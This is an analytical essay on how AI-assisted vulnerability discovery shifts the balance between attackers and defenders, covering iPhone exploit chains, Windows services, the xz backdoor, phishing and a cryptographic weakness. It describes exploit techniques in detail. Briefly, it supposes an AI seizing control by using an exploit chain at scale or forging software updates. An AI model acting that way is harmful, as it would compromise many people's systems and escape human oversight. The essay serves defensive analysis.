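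Ament and colleagues recommend keeping the fix private until it is ready to ship. This prevents attackers from studying the fix before release, but they can still compare the old and new versions of the program once the update is out. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. Mythos Preview used eight of them to take full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. No other model they tested did this with any of the flaws, so keeping source code secret still gives some protection against weaker models.

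Mozilla plans to go further by staggering its fixes, so that unshipped fixes for the page-display code and the sandbox are never public at the same time. An attacker could then learn only one part of an exploit chain from Mozilla's code and would have to find the other independently. Mozilla hasn't announced a start date, so nobody knows how well this will work. Staggering fixes would not have been enough to stop the latest attacks in Epoch AI's experiment, because GLM-5.3 found an extra flaw by itself.

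### Writing and installing patches

AI can also write patches. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a company's code and proposes fixes, and in its first three weeks customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is nearly ten times as many fixes as the open-source ledger records for seven months. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. If so, a model that writes better patches will do little for a project with nobody free to review them. Anthropic gives no figures on how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many of the patches worked.

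Automatic updates protect users well against slow attackers. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating company computers, typically offers a patch to 90% of devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11, so it would have protected most machines against an attack that slow. But Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update. Microsoft can shorten the wait for urgent flaws with patches that need no restart, but it has to know which flaws are urgent. It had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and used one rated "unlikely" to take full control.

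Many devices update far more slowly than browsers or office computers. Epoch AI's researchers worry most about router firmware and phone operating systems, where a fix can take weeks or months to arrive. Medical devices and industrial equipment may have to wait for scheduled maintenance. For such systems, Xiao and colleagues put more hope in preventing flaws than in patching them faster, for example by rewriting critical components in languages like Rust that rule out most memory errors.

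## Attack chains against iPhones and other heavily defended systems

Apple has tried most of the expensive ways to prevent attacks on the iPhone. It designs the phone's chips as well as its software, writes new code in a language that rules out most memory errors, and employs a team to attack its own protections. People still break into iPhones, though not often. If thorough defenders can protect a device from an attacker with a slightly stronger AI, the iPhone should be one of the first devices protected.

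### Operation Triangulation

In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed that somebody had been installing spyware on its employees' iPhones. The attack, which it named Operation Triangulation, began with an iMessage attachment and was zero-click, meaning the victim didn't have to open or tap anything. Kaspersky identified four zero-days, each used for a different step in the chain.

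| Flaw | Location | What it gave the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-41990 | Font handling | A foothold on the phone, from the message alone |
| CVE-2023-32434 | Kernel | Access to the phone's memory |
| CVE-2023-38606 | Undocumented chip feature | A way past a protection that holds even after the kernel falls |
| CVE-2023-32435 | Browser engine | Control of the browser in a later stage, which installed the spyware |

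The third flaw made the chain unusual. On most devices, an attacker who controls the kernel controls everything. Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024) explains that iPhones have a hardware protection that guards important memory even from someone who controls the kernel. The attackers bypassed it using a chip feature that Apple had never documented. Apple's own software didn't use the feature, so a model that read all of that software would not have found this flaw. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers learned of the feature.

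Malpedia, an encyclopaedia of malicious software, dates the group's activity to at least 2019, so it probably went unnoticed for about four years. AppleInsider reports that the chain of four flaws worked on iOS versions up to 16.2, released in December 2022, but the group may have used other flaws earlier. Estimates of the number of victims range from dozens to thousands.

*Operation Triangulation* (2023) describes an attack on iPhones that Kaspersky's researchers call the most sophisticated attack chain they had ever seen. They had already reported more than thirty zero-days that attackers were using. They discovered the attack in traffic on their own office Wi-Fi, and the campaign might have lasted much longer if the attackers had not targeted security researchers.

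Apple blocked the chip feature with a software update, but it can't always do this. In June 2026 Paradigm Shift, a Barcelona company that sells hacking tools to governments, disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of the chips in iPhones from 2018 and 2019. Apple cannot patch it (Belic, 2026, *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door*), so those phones will have the flaw for as long as people use them, however good Apple's scanners become.

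### Later chains, long and short

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that form five complete attack chains against iPhones. Together they cover every version of iOS from 13.0 (September 2019) to 17.2.1 (December 2023), according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026).

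Over about a year, the kit also passed from a commercial surveillance operation to state-linked spies and then to criminals seeking cryptocurrency, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (Underhill, 2026) puts the number of victims in the thousands. Most of a chain's expense is in building it, and a second group can use a copy for almost nothing. Later in March, Google reported that several groups had adopted another iPhone chain, DarkSword.

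Attackers on Android have sometimes avoided the best-defended code. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) examined the browser sandbox escapes Google discovered in 2025. All of them exploited flaws in the operating system or in software for the graphics chip, which the browser has to call to draw a page, rather than in the sandbox itself. One chain combined a flaw in Chrome with one in the library for Arm's Mali graphics chips and one in the Linux kernel. Google could have removed every flaw from Chrome's sandbox without stopping this kind of escape, because other organisations write much of the code around it.

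Another attack needed only one flaw. Samsung phones have a service that scans a user's pictures to provide AI features. It processed image files without a sandbox, using a library that lacked several standard protections. Someone who sent a malicious image over WhatsApp could take over the service and read every photo and video on the phone, although the victim usually had to tap the image to download it. This didn't give the attacker full control of the phone, but a spy who only wants the photos doesn't need it. The chance of a full chain falls steeply as defenders remove flaws from each layer, but it is a poor guide to the chance of attacks like this one, which stop at the first layer.

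### How many zero-days attackers use

Google's Threat Intelligence Group counts zero-days that attackers exploited before a patch was public. The table combines its latest figures with the 2023 share for company products, which comes from ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025).

| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
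| Operating systems, including phones | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Phone operating systems | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Company software and network equipment | About 36 | 36 | 43 |

SecurityWeek's *Google* breaks down the 2025 total by maker, with 25 for Microsoft, 11 for Google and 8 for Apple. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth of the total, or eight at most. Mozilla alone fixed 258 security bugs in Firefox that year, so attackers seem to use only a tiny share of the flaws that exist.

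The rise in phone zero-days from 9 to 15 partly reflects better defences. Charrier and colleagues explain that several 2025 chains used three or more flaws because newer protections had made shorter chains fail. If every chain had used three, the 15 flaws would make only five chains. Researchers also recovered more complete chains than before, which raises the count even if attacks don't increase.

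These counts include only detected attacks, and Triangulation shows how long a good attack can stay hidden. Charrier and colleagues suspect that browser attacks have fallen partly because browsers are harder to break and partly because attackers have become better at hiding their activity. Google could link only 42 of the 90 zero-days to anyone. Of those, 18 probably belonged to companies that sell surveillance tools, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. For the first time, these companies accounted for more zero-days than governments' own espionage groups.

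Apple estimates that a spyware chain against iPhones costs millions of dollars. In October 2025 it raised the top reward in its bounty programme to $2 million for a comparable chain, with bonuses that can take the payment above $5 million. Crowdfense, a broker that buys exploits, was offering $5–7 million for an iPhone chain in 2024. Prices are this high because few people can build such chains, so they should fall if AI can do much of the work.

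### Making whole classes of flaw unusable

Known spyware attacks on iPhones all exploit memory errors, which Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes as interchangeable. If Apple fixes one flaw in a chain, the attackers can usually replace it and keep the rest. Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) with the iPhone 17 in September 2025 to prevent such replacements.

With MIE, the phone sorts memory by the type of data it will hold, so a faulty pointer to one type of data rarely leads to another. The chip also gives each small block of memory a secret tag, which a program must present to use the block. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a program that writes past the end of one block can't continue into the next. The phone changes a block's tag before reusing the block, which stops attacks that rely on an old pointer to freed memory. There are only 16 possible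 tags, but an attacker who guesses wrong crashes the program and leaves a record. The protection is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

Apple's own researchers tested MIE by attacking it from 2020 to 2025. They tried to rebuild real spyware chains from the previous three years by replacing the blocked flaws with new ones, but could not get any of the chains to work again. MIE does not block a few types of flaw, such as an overflow that stays within a single block of memory, but Apple calls these extremely rare. This is Apple's assessment of its own product, although it also tested recent flaws that it thought were most likely to get through.

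Some outside evidence pointed the same way. ElcomSoft, which sells investigators tools for extracting data from phones, reports in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its software worked on devices with older chips but failed on those with MIE. TechSpot reports that the first public jailbreak (a tool that removes Apple's restrictions) for iOS 26 took 326 days to appear and worked only on chips from 2018 and 2019. That delay is weaker evidence, because fewer people may be trying to build jailbreaks than in the iPhone's early years.

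If MIE works as intended, a better bug finder gains less from its lead. In the earlier example with independent errors, a small lead gave the attacker one extra unfixed flaw. Suppose one flaw in ten would normally be usable and MIE reduces this to one in a hundred. On average, the lead then gives the attacker 0.01 extra usable flaws instead of 0.1. But an attacker who finds 1,000 unfixed memory errors can still expect ten usable ones. MIE therefore protects a phone much better if Apple has also removed most of the flaws.

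It also does nothing about mistakes that don't involve memory. Memory errors made up only about 35% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Many of the others were missing permission checks, design mistakes and flaws that let an outsider insert commands into a request. Such flaws are common in corporate network equipment, which attackers now target heavily.

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for journalists, politicians and other likely targets, switches off features that attackers often use. Attackers can't use a flaw in a feature that is off, however strong the AI that found it. Particle.news' *Google Unmasks 'Coruna' iPhone Exploit Kit Now Powering Espionage and Crypto Theft* reports that Lockdown Mode blocks Coruna. In March 2026 Apple said it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device with the setting turned on. This is encouraging, but Apple can only know of attacks that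 somebody has detected.

### AI-assisted attacks on Apple's defences

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of the macOS kernel on a Mac with MIE. Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April, and by 1 May the team had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped identify the flaws and build the exploit. According to Calif, the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but human experts had to help it get past MIE.

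Anthropic had announced the model less than three weeks before Dang's discovery, so Apple can't have had long to search its code with anything comparable. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) add in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* that both flaws were in components whose source code Apple publishes. Apple keeps much of its other code secret, but attackers can steal secret code. Charrier and colleagues describe Chinese-linked intruders who broke into technology companies in 2025 and may have taken source code that would help them find new flaws.

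Calif published the two flaws in July, after Apple fixed them, and challenged others to build their own exploit. Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, gave the task to an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K3. After 43 hours of active work, the agent could alter kernel memory but had not taken full control. The agent worked mostly on a virtual Mac, where one necessary step was harder than on a real one, and it wrote the published account of its work. The attempt is therefore only weak evidence about how far Kimi K3 trailed Mythos Preview, especially since Calif's experts had worked alongside their model.

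Calif then moved on to the iPhone. Its *iPhone* (2026) presents the attacks it demonstrated at a Paris conference on 16 October, including one through the messaging app Signal and another through iMessage. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* describes how a PDF sent through either app infected a phone running iOS 27.0.1. The resulting jailbreak was the first since iOS 9, in 2015, to survive a restart. It also bypassed MIE, as iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports. MIE had thus gone just under seven months on the Mac and thirteen on the iPhone without a publicly known bypass.

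Apple released iOS 27.2 on 26 October, and Calif believes the update closed most of the flaws behind this jailbreak. On 3 November the team showed an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, explains that the victim had to accept a PDF over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices. By default, an iPhone accepts AirDrop files only from contacts. The phone was running a version older than 27.2, and nobody has shown that the attack works on a phone with the update. But the hacked phone stayed hacked after Calif installed the update on it.

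Stefan Esser, a researcher on the team, dismissed Apple's statement about Lockdown Mode as mostly marketing. Esser thinks the setting can turn off features, tighten protections or force an attacker to get one click from the victim, but can't rule out an attack. That seems right, although needing a click from someone who expects to be a target is still a real obstacle.

ElcomSoft's tools also support the latest iPhones and iOS again. Katalov (2026), in *iOS Forensic Toolkit 10.14*, announced on 27 November that they now work on the iPhone 18 range with every version of iOS 27. Katalov notes that adding support for a new system and new devices usually takes many months, and that the company had not supported the latest of both for a very long time. Investigators need the phone in hand to use the tools, so this is a much easier attack than Calif's.

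Rechsteiner also reports that, according to a talk by the team, Calif had access to an unreleased cybersecurity model from OpenAI's Astra series and could take just a few hours to build attacks that needed at most one click. The model was probably GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November. If so, a small team broke into the newest version of one of the world's best-defended phones using a model that was a few weeks from release.

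It is hard to tell how much the model's lead contributed. Calif's members have years of experience with Apple's software, and nobody outside Apple knows how thoroughly the company had scanned iOS or with which models. The same team could repeat the search on iOS 27.0.1 with the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. If it found another complete chain in a similar time, the newer model would not have been the reason for the first success. If it found none, a lead of a few months would look much more dangerous.

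### Why successful attacks are rare

Triangulation, Coruna and all of Google's counts up to 2025 date from before defenders had models like Mythos Preview. They are strong evidence that a few skilled people could beat years of fuzzing, expert review and hardware protections. They are much weaker evidence about a phone whose maker has also run the best AI over all of its code, because such a scan might have found many of the flaws in those chains, though probably not the chip feature used in Triangulation.

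In autumn 2026 Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, the library that iPhones use to draw text and images. The Hacker News' *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads* (2026) reports that attackers may have been using it against selected people, and Calif thinks it could have allowed a zero-click attack through WhatsApp. Months after Mythos Preview appeared, Apple's software still had at least one serious flaw of the kind that spies look for. But the attackers may have found it years earlier, and we don't know whether they used AI.

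The small number of known attacks can also make phones look safer than they are, because it depends on how many chains attackers need as well as how many they could build. A spyware company with one working chain has little reason to use a second until Apple breaks the first. It also limits the number of victims, because each attack gives someone another chance to notice and report the flaws, after which a chain that cost millions of dollars stops working.

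An AI trying to seize control would have less reason to use a chain sparingly. It could use the chain once, on as many devices as possible, and it would not matter if Apple fixed the flaws the following week. Coruna's thousands of victims show that these chains work on a larger scale than spies usually attempt. The AI would still have to deal with differences between devices. Coruna's developers needed five chains to cover just over four years of iOS versions, and none of them works on an up-to-date iPhone.

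## Ways in that source-code scanning does not cover

No scan of Apple's software would have found the undocumented chip feature that attackers used in Operation Triangulation. Most break-ins get around code scans in simpler ways, such as phoning an employee, logging in with a stolen password or going through a supplier. A slightly stronger AI helps a lot with some of these routes and hardly at all with others.

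### How break-ins begin

Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the break-ins that its security company Mandiant investigated in 2025. SecurityWeek lists the most common ways in.

| How the attackers first got in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% |
| Voice phishing (deceiving someone by phone) | 11% |
| Access that another intruder already had | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
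| Email phishing | 6% |
| Everything else | 32% |

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the voice phishing figure counts only cases where Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in. The other figures presumably do too.

Verizon (2026) reported almost the same figure for exploits in its yearly report, 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). Stolen credentials accounted for 13% (Underhill, 2026, *2026 Verizon DBIR*). The incidents Verizon covered happened between November 2024 and October 2025, so both reports describe the period before Mythos Preview.

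If software makers had found and fixed every flaw before releasing their products, about a third of these break-ins would have had to start some other way. Some of the intruders who passed on their access to others must also have used a flaw. If they did so as often as the other intruders, the share would be about four percentage points higher.

Scanning the products people already use would have stopped far fewer breaches. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the flaws behind Verizon's 31% as known ones. If that is right, most of these victims needed to install a patch, and a better scanner would not have helped them. Many attackers would also have switched to another route. Criminals use whatever is easiest, so the shares show which ways in are easy today but not how many an attacker could do without.

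### Programs without public source code

Most commercial software ships as machine code. The maker can scan the source, as Microsoft does. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to fix flaws a new AI model had found. Microsoft's customers can't scan that source, and if they find a flaw another way, they have to wait for Microsoft to fix it.

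Attackers can work backwards from the machine code with a decompiler, which reconstructs something like source code but loses much of the information about how the program organises its data. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this on Windows. Its system, SLYP, gives a model a decompiler and tools for tracing which function calls which. After reporting a flaw, the model writes a small program to trigger it, runs the program on a live Windows machine and revises the program until a debugger confirms the crash.

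The main test covered services that run with high privileges and take requests from ordinary programs. Many of these services handle several requests at once, which can go wrong if two requests use the same memory. In the Windows print service, one function allocates a new block of memory, records its address and then copies data into it. If a second request arrives just before the copying starts, it frees the new block, and the first request copies its data into freed memory. An ordinary program can cause this on purpose to try to gain the service's privileges.

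SLYP found 39 zero-days, 31 in such services and 8 in the Windows kernel and its drivers. Microsoft has assigned 23 CVEs and paid $203,000 in bounties. The researchers also compared six models on 20 components that contained 64 functions known to be flawed, and on 40 cases where the model had to trigger a crash.

| Model | Flawed functions found, of 64 | False alarms | Crashes confirmed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
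| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 64 | 3 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 7 | 5 |

Four models found every flaw on the list, but the list contains only flaws that AI agents in the same study had found, plus some that outsiders had reported. It leaves out any flaw that both groups missed. Each model's score also combines its best of three runs on each component. Both choices may make the models look more alike than they are. Still, the pattern matches the results on open code, where models differed less at finding flaws than at proving they were real.

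Tools mattered as much as the model. With Anthropic's ordinary coding tool and a basic decompiler, Opus 4.6 found 49 of the functions and confirmed no crashes. When Lee and colleagues added SLYP's tools, it found 62 and confirmed 26 crashes. Even the weakest model with good tools did better than a conventional analysis program, which found at most 35 functions, with 216 false alarms.

Microsoft marked only one of the 39 zero-days as a duplicate of someone else's report. The researchers had deliberately chosen services that few people had examined, which may explain the low overlap.

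Secret source code slows down every attacker, and probably the weaker ones most. When Anthropic's models worked from Windows kernel patches, only Mythos Preview used any of them to take full control of the machine. A slightly stronger AI therefore helps an attacker here, but a software maker that scans its own source code may well have a larger advantage. Customers have to rely on the maker, install updates quickly and switch off services they don't need.

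A lead over commercially available models may matter more. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attack chains found by an unreleased research model. They include one-click attacks on Chrome and Safari, a way past the Android lock screen, a remote attack that disables Windows machines, and a way to run code on Linux without any action by the user. In April, Mythos Preview had failed to remotely exploit any of the flaws it found in the Linux kernel. If the new Linux chain exploits a kernel flaw, that is a large improvement in half a year.

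### Logic flaws

A scanner with access to the source can still miss a flaw when the code works as written but breaks a rule the program was meant to follow. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as not writing outside its own memory, from rules specific to one program, such as that each voter can vote only once. A tool like AddressSanitizer can check the first kind in any program, but it can't check the voting rule unless somebody specifies it.

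When models reviewed flawed code changes, they did worse on logic errors than on memory errors. Logic bugs rarely set off an oracle, which is an automatic check that detects a bug when it occurs, as a crash does for many memory errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, both historical and new, and concluded that the simplest methods worked best.

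For memory flaws, a good harness often compensated for a weaker model. If elaborate methods add little for logic flaws, finding them depends more on how well the model understands what the program is for, and a small lead in model ability should matter more. The experiment is only indirect evidence about the gap between models, because it compared methods. The code-review benchmark is better evidence, since logic errors accounted for the largest part of the newer OpenAI model's gain.

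Developers can help their scanners by writing down the rules a program must obey, and they can go further by proving that it obeys them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they also cover mistakes the compiler introduces.

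Proof does more than any other defence here to cancel a stronger AI's advantage. If a program provably never writes outside its memory, and the assumptions of the proof hold, even a much stronger AI won't find a way to make it do so. But a proof covers only the properties someone has stated, so proving that voting software is memory-safe does nothing to stop people voting twice.

### Chips and firmware

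A chip can leak a program's secrets even if the program has been proved correct. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, which affects most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If it guesses wrong, it throws away the results but leaves traces in its fast memory. Another program can use these traces to work out data it should not have access to. Software makers could make Spectre attacks harder, with some loss of speed, but only new chips could address the cause.

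Agents with a decompiler can probably search firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and hard drives, in much the same way as they search Windows, though SLYP's tests covered only Windows. A modest lead should help an attacker about as much in both cases, but the attacker has far longer to use firmware flaws because many owners never update these devices.

Chips are harder to judge. An attacker usually has to run experiments on the hardware, which takes time and equipment as well as intelligence. But defenders can take years to replace chips, so the first to find a serious flaw may be able to use it long after everyone else has caught up. The main defences are to design chips that limit the damage from any one mistake, isolate old devices from anything important, and replace devices when their makers stop supporting them.

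### Weak passwords and stolen logins

An attacker with a valid password doesn't need a software flaw. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Hiner, in the newsletter *The Deep View*, reports that the models got in through weak passwords and exposed endpoints, which are parts of a system that anyone on the internet can reach. Fortune (2026) reports that two of the three told Anthropic they had not noticed the intrusions.

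A slightly stronger AI has little advantage against targets like these. Weaker models can also guess passwords and look for exposed systems, as could simple programs long before language models existed. Defenders can also find such mistakes first without the best AI, but they need to check everything they own, including forgotten trial servers.

Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it, according to Passwork, which sells a password manager. An intruder who gets in through a flaw often uses stolen logins to go further. The intruder may not need a password, since Google Cloud describes attackers collecting session cookies and long-lived access tokens, which keep a person or program logged in. Hardware security keys make most stolen passwords useless, but a stolen token still works because the login is already complete. Short-lived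 tokens limit how long an intruder can use one.

Defenders also now have less time to respond. The median time between one intruder gaining access and passing it to another group fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks some of these handovers are automated, with the first intruder installing the second group's malware directly. A security team that investigates a minor alert the next morning will be too late. AI may help the defender more than the attacker here, because it can monitor the logs overnight.

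### Getting in through a supplier

Companies run a lot of software that they didn't write and can't inspect. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), drawing on The Washington Post, reports that the agents used flaws in other companies' administrative and sales software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

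Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited internal information from its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said they had not accessed customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, and it accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications.

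Both accounts can be true, since the agents got in quickly and Anthropic seems to have kept its most valuable assets separate from the systems they reached. But a real attacker would not have reported the break-in, and could have used the salaries and Slack messages to go further, for example by learning whom to impersonate.

The incident is relevant to whether a small lead matters because the victim had some of the best bug-finding models in the world, and Cathedral is unlikely to have had a stronger one. Anthropic could have scanned all of its own code with its best internal model and still had this problem, since the flaws were in products that other companies maintain. In the surviving-flaws formula, dᵢ for such a flaw depends on the supplier's scanner and how quickly the supplier fixes flaws. An attacker whose model is weaker than the strongest defender's may therefore still have a much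 better one than that defender's weakest supplier.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to company systems is an enormous problem for everyone. A company can give each application access only to the data it needs, keep its most important systems disconnected from these applications, and watch for unusual activity. Anthropic could also offer its suppliers free scans, as it already does for open-source projects. The scans would help only if the suppliers let Anthropic see their code and then fixed the flaws it found.

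### Code that somebody planted

A supplier's code may contain a flaw that someone added on purpose. Xz is a small compression tool, and in 2024 several Linux systems loaded its library into the program that handles remote logins. One overworked volunteer had maintained xz for years. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful fixes for about two years and became a second maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that would let the holder of a secret key run commands on an affected machine without logging in.

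Most of the backdoor was in compressed files that looked like test data. The script that began unpacking it and building it into the library was in the release archives but not in the public source repository, so a scan of the repository would have missed the step that made the backdoor work. The Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered it in March, after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few machines in normal use.

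In the formula, the defender's chance of finding a flaw is fixed, but an attacker who plants a flaw can lower it. Before submitting the code, the attacker can run every scanner on the market over it and keep rewriting it until none of them flags it, which doesn't happen with accidental flaws. A defender who uses only public models therefore has little protection against a careful attacker, even one whose AI is no better. A stronger model makes the attacker's job easier still, because it can probably write a better disguise and predict what reviewers will find suspicious.

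The defender's best response may be to use something the attacker can't test against in advance, such as a private model, an unusual harness or a later scan with next year's model. Some ordinary precautions would also have worked against the xz backdoor. A distribution can build its software from the public repository and compare the result with the release archive. Projects can require a second person to approve each release, although a patient attacker could also supply the second person. The login program didn't need a compression library, and the backdoor could not have reached the program without it.

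### Deceiving staff

Mandiant found that voice phishing was the second most common way in overall and the most common for cloud systems, at 23%. A caller might claim to be a locked-out employee and persuade the help desk to reset a password. Nothing is wrong with the software in this case. The help desk is allowed to reset passwords, but it resets one for the wrong person.

A better AI can presumably deceive more people, but a small improvement changes little when an attacker can keep trying. If each call has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 calls has an 87% chance of fooling at least one person. Raising the chance per call to 1.2% increases that to 91%. This assumes that nobody raises the alarm after the first few calls. Training helps most by getting staff to report strange calls, which protects their colleagues even if they can't be sure a call was an attack.

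Ensuring that fooling an employee doesn't give an attacker access is a stronger defence than relying on staff to recognise every fake, especially as AI voices improve. An employee who logs in with a hardware key has no password to read out to a caller, and the key won't work on a fake website. A help desk can call the employee back on a number it already has, or require a second employee to approve a reset. These rules work equally well against weak and strong AIs, as long as no one can persuade staff to make an exception.

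### Cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. Researchers at each company had discovered them independently while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics rather than the code, so every correct implementation has them and no code scan could have found them.

The companies did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves is affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Computers use these methods to agree on secret keys and to sign files so that others can check who made them. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors.

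Both companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. A joint government statement likewise said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). But on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These methods use different mathematics, chosen to withstand quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect the US standards for them.

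Replacing cryptography takes much longer than patching a browser, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method and some devices can't be updated. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. That could still be almost seven months away, about the longest lag AISI measured in 2026 between open-weight and closed models. Both companies are rich and know exactly what the problem is, and many others will take years.

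Even a quick migration can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt once they can. Medical records and diplomatic cables may still be sensitive in ten years.

A small lead could be worth more here than on any other route. An AI that could break common digital signatures might forge software updates and get into machines whose code has no flaws. It could do this to a great many systems at once, and Buterin's argument depends on that being impossible. Nobody has said that the weaknesses found so far allow anything like this. Both companies reported those weaknesses instead of using them, but a leader that wanted control would have kept them secret.

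Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that a discovery of this kind might not stay secret for long. This is weak evidence, because it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also concede that laboratories outside the United States are doing research.

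Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the real measure of readiness is how easily an organisation can replace one algorithm with another. A stronger model might also find a weakness in the post-quantum methods, some of which researchers have studied for less time than RSA. Many systems can use an old and a new method together when they agree on a key, so an attacker has to break both. This adds little overhead and protects against a mistake in either method, but a system that still accepts old signatures alone remains exposed to a forged update.
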